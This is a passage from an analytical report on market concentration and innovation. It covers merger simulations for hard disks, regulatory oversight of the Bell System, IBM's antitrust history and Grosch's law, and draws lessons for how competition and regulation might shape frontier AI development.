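They then simulated how the industry would have developed under different merger rules. The results below come from slides with the same title (Igami and Uetake, 2019).

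| Regulators block mergers once the number of firms is | Innovations | Mergers | Firms that quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (so they allow every merger) | 45.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 2 or fewer | 47.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 or fewer (close to actual policy) | 48.8 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 4 or fewer | 49.4 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 6 or fewer | 50.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 |

Allowing every merger cuts innovation by about 7 percent compared with actual policy, and a much stricter rule adds about 3.5 percent. Stricter rules add so little because regulators can block a weak firm's merger but can't keep the firm from going bankrupt. The one advantage of permissive rules is that the prospect of a lucrative buyout attracts entrants and investment early on, but in this industry the later loss of competition outweighed it.

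### Why an HHI is weak evidence

It is hard to learn much from a concentration figure alone. A firm may be large because it invented something better, in which case innovation caused the concentration. Akimitsu reviews several economists' warnings on this point, including Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms are winning customers. The figures also depend on the boundaries of the market. One study found that concentration in the United States rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

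In the model behind the inverted U, fiercer competition raises the average HHI. When the two firms in an industry have equal technology, they split the sales and the HHI is 5,000. When one is ahead, it takes every sale and the HHI is 10,000. Fiercer competition makes industries spend more time with one firm ahead.

Shapiro suggests looking instead at whether a better product would win customers from rivals, whether the inventor would keep the reward or lose it to imitators, and whether combining two firms' assets would let them do research that neither could do alone. None of these depends directly on concentration. But he thinks that when only a few firms are working on the same problem and two of them merge, regulators should presume the merger will slow innovation unless the firms show otherwise. His example is Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme treatments for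 Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. In 2004 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge their merger, partly because research had found no general link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thinks the lack of a general link was a poor reason to allow it.

### How quickly AI models lose their customers

The best direct evidence on AI comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which uses weekly data on 358 model versions from 41 developers sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026, including each version's price and measured capability. A version's capability doesn't change once it is on sale, so any loss of market share must come from changes around it.

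A typical frontier model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent after a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, or about two thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Price cuts hardly mattered because developers rarely changed the price of a version once it was on sale. The cost of a given level of capability fell about 71 percent a year because new versions offered more for the money. Each of the four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues tracked closely faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases from rivals during its life, more than one every two weeks.

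The market was growing so fast that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite its tiny share. Versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and they lost none of their share of translation. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so large companies with contracts probably move more slowly. Still, AI developers clearly face competition in which a better product wins customers quickly.

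Close rivals seem to hurt each other most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the sharpest falls in share prices were among other Chinese AI developers, while American developers and chipmakers lost less.

None of this proves that more competition means faster progress, because frequent releases are not the same as faster research. In a model by Zhang and colleagues, a rival's improvement even lowers the value of a developer's own next improvement unless the developer's version has more than about 68 percent of the market, and no version had that much. Taken literally, this means a developer should find it less profitable to chase a rival that speeds up, which is the opposite of the usual picture of a race. The calculation holds prices fixed and covers only sales, so it leaves out prestige and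 the belief that the first developer to reach some milestone will win everything. Those motives may well be stronger than sales in AI.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest less than would be best for society, because the profit a better model takes from rivals is only about three quarters of the benefit customers get without paying for it. Their calculation counts only profits and benefits to customers, not accidents or misuse, so it can't show that faster progress would be better.

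### What carries over to AI

The Intel result probably doesn't apply to AI. An Intel monopoly had to innovate because its new products competed with the old ones customers already owned, whereas most AI customers pay for use and don't own a model. AI customers also seem to be the kind for whom Goettler and Gordon found that competition helps, because they respond more to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share about fifteenfold, while doubling its price cuts its share by only about two fifths. They warn that the price effect may be larger than estimated, but the gap between the two effects is wide.

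The effect of concentration on innovation depends partly on how easily firms can copy each other. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, easier copying keeps firms level, so competition can increase further before it starts to slow innovation. Shapiro worries that quick imitation removes the reward for innovating. Goettler and Gordon find that a duopoly innovates faster than a monopoly when copying is moderately easy, but slower when copying is very easy or impossible. Copying in frontier AI may be moderately easy. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the leaders, and a typical frontier version has lost about half its share by that age. Imitators therefore arrive too late to take most of what a developer earns from being first, at least while the lag stays that long.

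The hard disk finding, that the incentive to innovate rises steeply with the first few competitors and then levels off, is the most likely to apply to AI. With three leading developers, AI is near the steep part, where losing one would reduce the incentive to innovate, while a tenth or eleventh developer would matter little. But hard disks were interchangeable goods in a mature industry that almost no new firms were entering. AI still attracts new firms, which should reduce the effect of a merger.

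These effects are also small. Changing the number of competitors in the simulations moved innovation by 2 to 7 percent, while spending on compute for frontier AI has been growing about threefold a year. None of these industries had research projects whose cost rose that fast, so the studies provide little evidence on the best modern version of Schumpeter's argument, that two merged developers could pool their chips and train a model neither could train alone. When Intel was simulated as a monopoly, research spending doubled and progress increased by 4 percent. This suggests that pooling money can bring diminishing returns, but a developer with twice the chips might do better.

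Arrow's argument applies most strongly to a developer that nobody can catch. A merger of the leading American developers wouldn't create one while Chinese developers are a few months behind, because customers would soon leave the merged company if it slowed down. A developer would need a lead of years or a legal barrier to entry to be that secure, and its pace would then depend mostly on what its managers and regulators wanted. American telephone service worked roughly this way under the Bell System for much of the twentieth century.

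## What happened to progress and oversight under the Bell System?

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all of the American telephone system under government regulation. Its laboratory produced some of the century's most important inventions. But regulators never understood much about what the company spent or planned, and it took antitrust suits to change how it treated competitors.

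### The company and its laboratory

AT&T began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company and later became the parent of the group, known as the Bell System. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T kept its own network but promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without approval. The Communications Act of 1934 set up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service, while the states regulated local service.

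*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that by 1974 Bell had about a million employees, or 1.1 percent of the American workforce. It provided more than 85 percent of local service and 85 percent of long-distance service, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82 percent of the equipment market. A market in which one firm has an 85 percent share has an HHI above 7,200.

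AT&T considered itself a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could run the network more cheaply than several. *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, describes a second defence of the monopoly. AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the surplus to keep local, rural and home service cheap. A competitor could take the customers who paid more than cost and leave AT&T with those it subsidised.

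The same arrangement paid for Bell Laboratories. The local companies passed a share of their revenue to AT&T for research and recovered it through customers' bills. Since no rival could take those customers, AT&T could reasonably fund projects that might take twenty years to bring returns. Bell Labs also worked alongside a manufacturer and the companies that ran the network, which gave its researchers practical problems to solve and a place to test solutions. Its inventions include the transistor, the solar cell, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system, and its work has earned nine Nobel Prizes.

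Secure income also let AT&T withhold inventions. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded. This is a clear example of Arrow's argument about monopolists, since the new product threatened profits the company already earned.

### What the regulator could see

The FCC controlled Bell's prices by limiting its profits. Each year the company could collect

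R = E + r × B,

where E is its expenses, B (the "rate base") is the value of its equipment and other property, and r is the rate of return that regulators allowed. If r is 10 percent, an extra $1 billion of equipment adds $100 million to the profit the company may earn that year, whether or not customers need the equipment. A regulator therefore has to check E and B as well as r.

The FCC spent most of its effort on r, the allowed rate of return. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson used an example to show that the valuation of Bell's property mattered more. On property valued at $50 billion, cutting the rate from 10 to 8 percent lowers the profit from $5 billion to $4 billion. But if the right valuation is $20 billion, the profit at 10 percent should be only $2 billion. Johnson was dissenting from *In the Matter of American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1971), an order in which the FCC dropped its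 inquiry into Bell's costs because it lacked the staff. The company had $40 billion in assets, and nobody had investigated it thoroughly for about thirty years before 1965.

When the FCC later went ahead with the inquiry, it assigned about 50 people, spent roughly $4 million and received more than a million pages of documents from AT&T. *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed To Deal With A Changing Domestic Telecommunications Industry* (1981) describes the results. It is a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Maintenance cost $1.3 billion in 1972, almost a third of Bell's interstate expenses before tax. The FCC concluded that AT&T had offered no real evidence that this spending was reasonable, but it disallowed none of it because its own staff could not prove waste. The judge in the case doubted that anyone at the agency knew enough engineering,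 accounting and management to evaluate the figures.

Oversight of Bell's plans was no better. The law required AT&T to get permission before it built new interstate lines. The FCC applied this only to transmission lines, not to equipment such as switches, so by one official's estimate it reviewed only 3 to 5 percent of the rate base. AT&T had usually made its decisions several years before it applied. The FCC had two positions for studying the network in 1975 and eight in 1979. In 1981, GAO was still asking Congress to let the FCC demand long-term construction plans.

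The FCC did little even when AT&T clearly exceeded a limit. AT&T's own report for 1978 showed a return of 10.22 percent when the maximum was 10 percent, an excess of about $99 million. The FCC opened an inquiry into which figure to use and how to respond, but had not settled either question by August 1981.

*United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (Greene, 1987), a later ruling by the judge who handled the breakup, recounts testimony from two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated Bell. Bernard Strassburg said the agency relied largely on Bell for technical information and had very little ability to check what Bell told it. Walter Hinchman did not think the agency had been at all effective at controlling Bell's competitive practices.

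### Keeping other equipment off the network

For decades, AT&T forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied to its telephones, arguing that faulty equipment could damage the network or endanger its workers. Because this argument was reasonable in principle, AT&T could also use it to exclude harmless products.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, according to the court's opinion in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States*. In popular versions of the story, some of which Jones Day (2019) collects, AT&T instead took the maker to the FCC after an AT&T lawyer saw an advertisement for the device. The FCC held hearings in 1950, issued an initial decision against the maker in 1951, and took more than four years to reach its final decision, in December 1955, which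 also sided with Bell. A federal court overruled the FCC the following year.

AT&T's next set of rules, filed in April 1957, still had a general ban on equipment "not furnished by the telephone company". AT&T used the ban against the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone to a two-way radio so that someone in an oil field, for example, could take a call. The FCC counted about 3,500 Carterfones sold between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies told their subscribers that using one broke the rules. In 1968 the FCC unanimously found that Bell's rules had been unlawful since they took effect (*Carterfone Stay*, 1968).

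AT&T then replaced the ban with a requirement that, from January 1969, customers connect other companies' equipment only through a protective device supplied by Bell. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes how dozens of start-ups saw a chance to sell modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines, and then struggled for years to get equal treatment. Some experts, including a National Academy of Sciences panel, agreed that the network needed protection. But evidence at Bell's later antitrust trial showed that the devices were overdesigned and slow to arrive, and that identical equipment sold by AT&T did not need them. By 1979, thirty-one years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint, the FCC had switched to registering safe equipment, and the network went on working normally.

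The FCC's own decisions caused part of the delay. It ruled against Hush-A-Phone, and in the 1970s it refused to let MCI, then a young company, sell ordinary long-distance service until a court overruled it. This may have been regulatory capture, or the FCC may have agreed with AT&T that cheap local service depended on the monopoly.

### The suits of 1949 and 1974

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, seeking to separate Western Electric from the telephone companies. The FCC told the department that separation was unnecessary, and the two sides settled in 1956 through a court-approved agreement called a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents to anyone who wanted them and stay out of other businesses, including computers. A congressional committee later said the circumstances of the settlement suggested political and other corrupt influences.

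The Justice Department sued again in 1974 and asked for a breakup. By then it had complaints from MCI and the equipment makers, and it made the FCC's failure a central part of its case. A regulator has to catch each new practice, and Greene describes Bell's strategies as "ever-changing". A breakup removes the reason for the practices, because a local telephone company that sells no long-distance service gains nothing by obstructing a long-distance rival.

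AT&T's importance to the country made the case hard to carry through. The Defense Department argued that a breakup would damage military communications, and a task force from several other departments recommended that President Reagan drop the suit. William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused. AT&T settled in January 1982, about three weeks before the trial was due to end. Two years later it gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones, and kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Customers paid more for local service afterwards and reported being less satisfied with it.

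### What the settlements did to innovation

The two settlements offer an unusual chance to see how the monopoly had affected innovation. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studies the 1956 decree, which required Bell to license its existing patents free of charge but let it charge reasonable royalties on later ones. The paper pairs Bell's patents with very similar patents held by other companies and compares how much later invention built on each group. Anything else that affected a whole field of technology should show up in both groups.

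In the working-paper version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that invention building on Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. The lasting gains were all outside telecommunications. The most likely reason is that small companies could use Bell's patents for free to make products for other industries, but those making telephone equipment still had to sell to Bell, which bought from Western Electric.

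The 1984 breakup opened those customers to other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of the equipment that Bell's companies bought fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. To measure the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 technology groups exposed to the breakup with 6,144 related groups where Bell had not been active. They took the groups from the Patent Office's classification and counted one as exposed if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. Patenting in the two sets moved together until 1982 and then diverged.

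| Change after the breakup | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patents in exposed technologies | +19.0% (95% interval 7.0 to 31.1) |
| The same, leaving out Bell and its successors | +20.8% |
| Patents by Bell and its successors | −24% |
| Bell's highly cited patents | +37% |
| Number of different technical approaches in use | +8.9% |

The 19 percent increase equals about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63 percent of the increase, so many of the gains came from firms that had the skills before 1982 but lacked a market.

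The estimates for Bell itself are less certain. Watzinger and Schnitzer had no second Bell System to compare it with, so they built an artificial one from the patent records of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent), weighted to match Bell's patenting before the breakup. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison overstates Bell's decline. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, although research spending in the industry jumped at the same time. The data end in 1990, so they can't show whether Bell Labs' long-range research faded later, after AT&T split up again in 1996.

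Bell Labs was a great laboratory, but the monopoly may still have slowed progress. The estimates suggest that a more open industry would have invented more in total, even though Bell would have patented less.

### Was Bell's future easy to predict?

Because one company decided what to build and when, routine expansion of the telephone network was probably easy to foresee, at least for Bell's own planners. But even they made large errors. In 1972 the interstate network had so much spare capacity that FCC staff wanted to strike $305.7 million, about 2 percent, from the rate base. AT&T said it had forecast high growth in demand that did not arrive. The FCC kept the amount in the rate base because it had approved the lines and had never studied how fully AT&T used them.

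Demand for new products was harder to forecast, even though AT&T's monopoly let it decide when they went on sale. AT&T started selling the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, to businesses in Pittsburgh in 1970, and its executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The service was expensive and of little use until other people had it too. No more than a few hundred sets were ever in commercial use, and AT&T dropped the service.

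Mobile phone service came late despite the demand for it. In 1947, Bell Labs engineers described a cellular system that would divide a city into small areas, each with its own low-powered transmitter, so that many callers could use the same frequencies at once. American Heritage reports that waiting lists for the older car-phone service formed wherever Bell offered it, but commercial cellular service began only in October 1983. Much of the delay came from the FCC, which reserved most of the suitable radio frequencies for television. Anyone forecasting the launch date in 1950 would have had to predict the behaviour of a regulator as well as a company, and knowing that the technology was possible would have helped little.

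According to a well-known story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in about 1980 to expect only 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000, which supposedly kept AT&T out of the business. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* presents the number as a forecast for the United States, where the actual figure was 109 million. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* presents it as a forecast for the whole world. The story is weak evidence because the two versions disagree about something so basic. Another explanation for AT&T's absence from mobile service in the 1980s is that the 1982 settlement gave Bell's cellular business to the regional companies.

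A better-documented forecast from the same period is Motorola's 1980 projection, reproduced in Time, of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. It isn't clear whether this meant sales in that year or the total sold by then. According to RCR Wireless, the country had a million subscribers less than four years after launch and more than 60 million after fifteen years. Motorola made mobile phones and so had a reason to look for a large market, but its forecast was still far too low. Bell's monopoly therefore probably did not cause these errors.

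### How far the case carries over to AI

A single regulated AI developer would probably present the same basic difficulty as Bell. The government would know whom to regulate, but it would depend on that company for most of its information. Giving outside evaluators an employee's access, as Amodei proposes, would directly address this dependence if the evaluators have enough expertise to interpret what they see. The FCC could not judge a maintenance budget even with a million pages of Bell's documents.

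AI is harder to oversee than the Bell System was because it changes faster. Nina Cornell, an economist who testified for the government in the Bell case, thought regulation was especially weak where technology changed very fast. According to History of Computer Communications, the FCC's inquiry into Bell's costs took six years, and another dispute over Bell's prices that began in 1961 took twenty. Frontier AI models lose most of their market share much faster than that.

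In other ways, an AI regulator has an easier job. The FCC had to decide what a telephone call should cost, which required it to understand the whole company. A regulator concerned with dangerous abilities can test a model directly, without knowing whether the developer spends too much on data centres. This works only for models that the developer hands over, and an AI company could keep a system to itself, as AT&T did with the answering machine.

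Bell also had power over competitors because every long-distance company and telephone maker needed its local lines to reach customers. No AI developer has this power, since others can sell models without permission from OpenAI or Google. The nearest equivalent is the cloud companies' control of compute, but a developer treated poorly by one can switch to another, a choice that Hush-A-Phone and Carter never had.

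## What happened to progress and oversight while IBM dominated computing?

In the 1960s IBM led American computing almost as completely as Bell led telephone service, but no agency set its prices or reviewed its plans. The government could restrain it only through antitrust law, and the threat of a lawsuit changed IBM's behaviour more than any court ruling did. Computing improved quickly throughout this period, but the cheap small computers that ended IBM's dominance came mainly from other companies. They also invalidated a forecasting rule that had seemed reliable for decades.

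### IBM's share and the System/360

IBM started in 1911 making machines that tabulated data, and by the early 1930s it had about 85 percent of the market for punched-card machines. It then took the lead in mainframes, the large central computers that companies and government agencies began using in the 1950s.

In 1964 IBM launched the System/360, a family of computers that ranged from small to very large and ran the same software. A customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its programs, and IBM could maintain one design instead of many. Showalter and Edelson (2025), in *Captured Innovation*, report that IBM's annual profit rose from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969. They think competition from other computer makers pushed IBM to gamble on the System/360.

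IBM's System/360 family made nearly all the machines the company was earning money from obsolete at once, and its president, Thomas Watson Jr., did not want to repeat that. He adopted a rule that IBM would never announce a technology that needed more than a quarter of its production. The rule follows the logic of Arrow's argument about monopolists. IBM still brought out a successor family in 1970, so the rule probably held back radical changes more than ordinary improvements. An IBM researcher published one radical change, a new way of organising databases. The company that became Oracle was founded in 1977 to sell software based on it, and IBM took a decade after publication to offer its own.

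IBM's share of the industry depends on how one defines the industry. The 70 percent figure below is the Justice Department's estimate, as reported in Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2023). The other figures come from Levy and Welzer's *System Error* (1985).

| Market | Year | IBM's share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, by revenue | 1960s | about 70% |
| Revenue of the 100 largest American data-processing firms | 1968 | 50% |
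| The same | 1972 | 37% |
| The same | 1979 | 31% |
| The same | 1983 | about 36% |
| Mainframe sales | 1983 | 73.8% |

A firm with 70 percent of a market contributes 4,900 points to its HHI, and a firm with 31 percent contributes 961. IBM kept most of the mainframe business while mainframes became a smaller part of computing.

### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued IBM in 1952 over its punched-card business, and the two sides settled in January 1956, one day after the Bell settlement. IBM had only rented out its machines, which kept customers dependent on it. The consent decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (U.S. District Court, 1956), covered electronic computers as well as card machines. IBM had to offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to its rental terms, sell parts to independent repair firms and license its patents to anyone who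 asked. It also had to move its "service bureau" business, which processed other companies' data for a fee, into a separate subsidiary.

Wiener, writing in Tech Monitor, credits the decree with creating independent businesses that leased, traded and maintained IBM machines. But IBM still had about 70 percent of the market when the government sued again in 1969.

The decree also outlasted the market it was written for. In 1994 IBM asked a court to release it, and Passell (1994), in *I.B.M. and the Limits of a Consent Decree*, noted that it seemed odd to restrain a company that was cutting staff to survive. The Justice Department still thought the decree usefully limited IBM's power in computers. In 1996 the department agreed to phase out the remaining terms over five years, so some rules from a punched-card case would last about 45 years.

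### Pricing software separately

Until 1969 IBM charged one price for a computer, its software, training and support. This practice, called bundling, made it hard for other companies to sell programs to IBM's customers, who had already paid for IBM's software. In December 1968 Watson announced that IBM would start charging separately. In June 1969 IBM put separate prices on 17 applications and cut hardware prices by 3 percent. Operating systems, the software that runs the machine, stayed free.

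Historians disagree about why IBM stopped bundling software with its computers. Economists who had worked for IBM on its antitrust defence found no evidence in the trial record that the lawsuit influenced the decision. IBM also had a business reason, since software had grown from about a twentieth of its research and development costs in 1960 to about a third in 1969. Campbell-Kelly (1995), in *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990*, considers the question unresolved, but he points out that several rivals kept bundling for a few years to gain an advantage over IBM. That suggests customers liked bundling and that IBM gave up something valuable by ending it.

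The people involved were clearer about the motive. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams, a member of the IBM task force that worked out the change, said its main purpose was to avoid a Justice Department suit. He thought IBM would have delayed the change another five years if it could. Wu adds that IBM's top lawyer expected to lose if IBM had to defend bundling in court, and that Watson's memoir confirms the motive. These accounts are much better evidence than the lack of such admissions in the trial record, since IBM's lawyers had every reason to keep them out.

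The software industry existed before separate pricing. Campbell-Kelly cites an estimate that 2,800 firms were writing programs under contract in 1967, so Showalter and Edelson are wrong when they write that they know of no independent software company in the United States at the end of 1968. But packaged software, meaning finished programs that a company sells to many customers, barely existed. One catalogue listed only 47 such products in 1967.

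Mark IV, a $30,000 file-management program and the best-selling package, had 44 sales by late 1968. It had 170 installations by spring 1969, after Watson's announcement, and 600 by 1973. By 1972, 81 vendors offered 275 packages to life insurers alone, an industry that had largely relied on IBM's free software. American spending on software products rose about elevenfold between 1970 and 1980, from $250 million to $2.7 billion, while spending on programming services rose fourfold, according to the encyclopedia article *Software Industry*.

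Other factors also favored separate pricing. The System/360 had given software companies a large number of compatible machines to write for, and big programs were becoming too expensive for most customers to write themselves. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that separate pricing would probably have come without any antitrust case, because computer companies are always bundling and unbundling. Campbell-Kelly agrees that a packaged-software industry would have developed eventually, but thinks IBM's decision sped it up by persuading customers that software was worth paying for. Williams's remark suggests that legal pressure brought the change forward by about five years, a long time in a young industry, though this is only one person's guess.

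### The thirteen-year suit

The new prices did not satisfy the government. The Justice Department had sued to break up IBM in January 1969, in the last week of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. It accused IBM of protecting a monopoly by bundling, by selling "fighting machines" with unusually low expected profits to draw buyers away from rivals, and by announcing products long before it could deliver them.

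Preparing for trial took six years. The department lost a valuable source of evidence in 1973, when Control Data, a rival with its own suit against IBM, settled. Control Data had built a huge database of IBM's alleged misconduct and had been helping the government. Under the settlement, it gave the database to IBM, which destroyed it. The settlement also let Control Data buy the service-bureau company, which IBM had set up under the 1956 decree, for about a quarter of its market value.

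The trial took another six years. The judge set almost no limits on testimony, so one government witness spent more than six months on the stand, and lawyers spent whole days reading earlier testimony aloud. IBM called 856 witnesses. Wu thinks the case did a lot of good, but he does not defend how the government and the court ran it, and he says the government needed a clearer theory from the start. Crandall and Jackson (2011), in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries*, think the problem is more basic, because any remedy for a fast-changing industry is based on conditions that will soon be out of date.

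The computer industry changed a great deal during the government's antitrust case against IBM. Minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department, spread through the 1970s, and IBM did not enter that market until 1975. The first modern microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, appeared in 1971. An IBM System/370 mainframe cost about $700,000 in 1970, while IBM's first personal computer cost about $1,500 in 1981. The government had originally asked the court to stop IBM from selling hardware that earned much less than its other products. Crandall and Jackson point out that such an order could have kept IBM from competing with Apple.

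William Baxter, the antitrust chief who had refused to drop the Bell case, dropped the IBM case on 8 January 1982, the day he announced the Bell settlement. The Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) records his reasons. IBM still had a very large market share, but a monopoly is legal if a company gets and keeps it lawfully, and the evidence of unlawful conduct was very weak. His deputy argued that the Bell settlement would help by freeing AT&T to compete with IBM in computers. AT&T tried, buying the computer maker NCR in 1991, but never became a major competitor.

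### Did the suit itself change anything?

Wu argues that the pending case restrained IBM like a policeman standing beside it. IBM's lawyers decided what people could say in meetings, and its developers could not buy rivals' machines to study them. He sees the same caution in the IBM personal computer of 1981. IBM built it with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and let Microsoft sell that system to other manufacturers, which then made compatible machines. Wu accepts that IBM bought outside parts mainly for speed, because the team had only about a year. But he notes that speed can't explain why IBM didn't make its contract with Microsoft exclusive, since doing so would not have taken longer. His argument is plausible, though there is far less direct testimony for it than for the software decision.

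Levy and Welzer think the suit hurt customers. A company that expects a court to take away its future market share has less reason to keep prices low now, and losing customers makes it look less like a monopoly. IBM's share of the top 100 firms' revenue fell by 2 percentage points from 1961 to 1968 and by 13 from 1968 to 1972. Studies that adjusted for speed and memory found that IBM charged 30 to 40 percent more than its rivals in 1967, 10 to 35 percent more in 1971, and 20 percent less in 1981–83, when its prospects in court were good.

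These figures don't show that the suit raised prices. The premium already existed in 1967, when the investigation began, and it was no higher in 1971. By the early 1980s IBM also faced makers of compatible mainframes, which could explain the discount. If IBM kept its prices high because of the suit, the high prices made room for new competitors, which was much of what the government wanted.

### Grosch's law

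The computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed in 1953 that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply you must do it a hundred times as fast. People came to know this as Grosch's law, usually in the form

P = k × C²,

where P is a computer's power, C is its price and k is a constant for machines sold at the same time. If a $1 million computer has one unit of power, the law gives the following.

| Price | Power | Power per $1 million |
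|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| $2 million | 4 | 2 |
| $10 million | 100 | 10 |

Under Grosch's law, twice the price buys four times the computing power. If ten departments each buy a $1 million computer, they get 10 units of power between them, but if they pool their money to buy one $10 million computer, they get 100. Anyone who believed the law would therefore forecast that computing would move to ever larger central machines.

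For a long time the data seemed to fit the law. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) re-examines a well-known study by Kenneth Knight and finds that his data for 1953 to 1961 come close to the law if one trend covers all the years, but the individual years don't fit it well. Nobody has reliable figures for what these computers cost to build, so such studies rely on what customers paid, and their results can't show whether the law describes the technology or only how computers were priced.

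Grosch himself thought his law kept fitting partly because the industry used it to set prices, which made it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalls drawing the line in 1949 or 1950 through a few points, some of them guesses, before anyone was mass-producing computers. If IBM charged twice as much for a machine four times as fast, its prices fit the law whatever the machines cost to make, and IBM had most of the market. The swing from a large premium to a discount also suggests that strategy, as well as cost, determined what IBM charged. But IBM's pricing can't explain the original line, which Grosch drew before IBM was selling mainframes.

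Microprocessors broke the pattern because manufacturers could make them in huge numbers and spread the design cost over all of them. For Grosch's law to hold, a $700,000 mainframe would have needed to be about 218,000 times as powerful as a $1,500 personal computer on sale at the same time, and no mainframe came close. Haim Mendelson found in *Economies of scale in computing* that by the 1980s larger computers gave no more power per dollar than smaller ones. A critic replied in a letter, *Grosch's Law*, that Mendelson had assumed this result. Grosch objected that a cheap desktop machine could do little real work until its owner added disks, printers and software, and that the whole system still followed his law. But by the early 1990s computers built from microprocessors had displaced most mainframes and minicomputers.

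In 1968 a forecaster using Grosch's law could probably have predicted the price of IBM's next mainframe fairly well, since IBM largely decided it, but would have missed the personal computer. A regularity that depends on one dominant firm's choices can hold until an entrant with different costs arrives, and a long record of good fit does not show that it is about to fail. Growth in training compute is similarly vulnerable because it depends partly on a few companies continuing to spend more, and they could stop. The fall in prediction error as compute grows is less vulnerable, because researchers measured it directly and no seller set it.

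### IBM and today's AI developers

IBM's history is some evidence that a dominant firm without a regulator will change its conduct if it fears a serious lawsuit. But antitrust law deals with competition, and it gave the government no way to check whether a product was safe to release. That mattered little with mainframes, because a slow case mostly cost customers money. A dangerous AI system could cause harm before the government filed a case.

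No AI developer is as secure as IBM was. To leave IBM, customers had to convert their software and retrain their staff, while many AI customers can switch easily, and three companies keep overtaking one another. Showalter and Edelson see a parallel in Google, whose researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They argue that Google held the technology back to protect its search business until a competitor entered the market. If so, competition ended the delay within a few years, without a lawsuit. Anyone who judged the state of AI by Google's products during the delay would have underestimated it.

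However, very small newcomers threaten an AI leader less than they threatened IBM. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program that persuaded many businesses to buy a personal computer, reportedly cost $500 to launch in 1979. Training a frontier model costs far more. Open models that run on consumer hardware may be the closest equivalent of the personal computer, but they are still less capable than the leading models.

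## Is a technology more predictable when fewer firms make it?

Having fewer firms probably doesn't make a technology more predictable. In an industry with only a few firms, one firm's good or bad luck affects the whole industry, which makes forecasting harder. But a few firms can more easily agree on a schedule and keep to it. Chipmakers kept to one for decades, although far more than a few firms were involved. Simple trends forecast some technologies much better than others, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether concentration is the reason.

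### Averaging across firms

An industry total, such as all the money AI developers spend on compute, adds up the results of many firms. If the firms' surprises are unrelated, some of them cancel out. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, gives a simple formula for how much surprise remains. Suppose each firm's output changes by an unpredictable percentage each year, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. A firm with share s of the market moves the total by s times its own change. The squares of independent spreads add up, so the spread of the total is

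σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + …) = σ × √(HHI / 10,000).

The table shows the result for equal-sized firms that each have a spread of 30 percent. In the last column, half of the variance in each firm's changes comes from something that affects every firm alike. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Number of equal firms | Spread of the total, unrelated shocks | Spread of the total, half-shared shocks |
|---|---|---|
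| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 22% |

If their shocks were unrelated, four developers with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would have a spread of about 16 percent, close to that of three equal developers.

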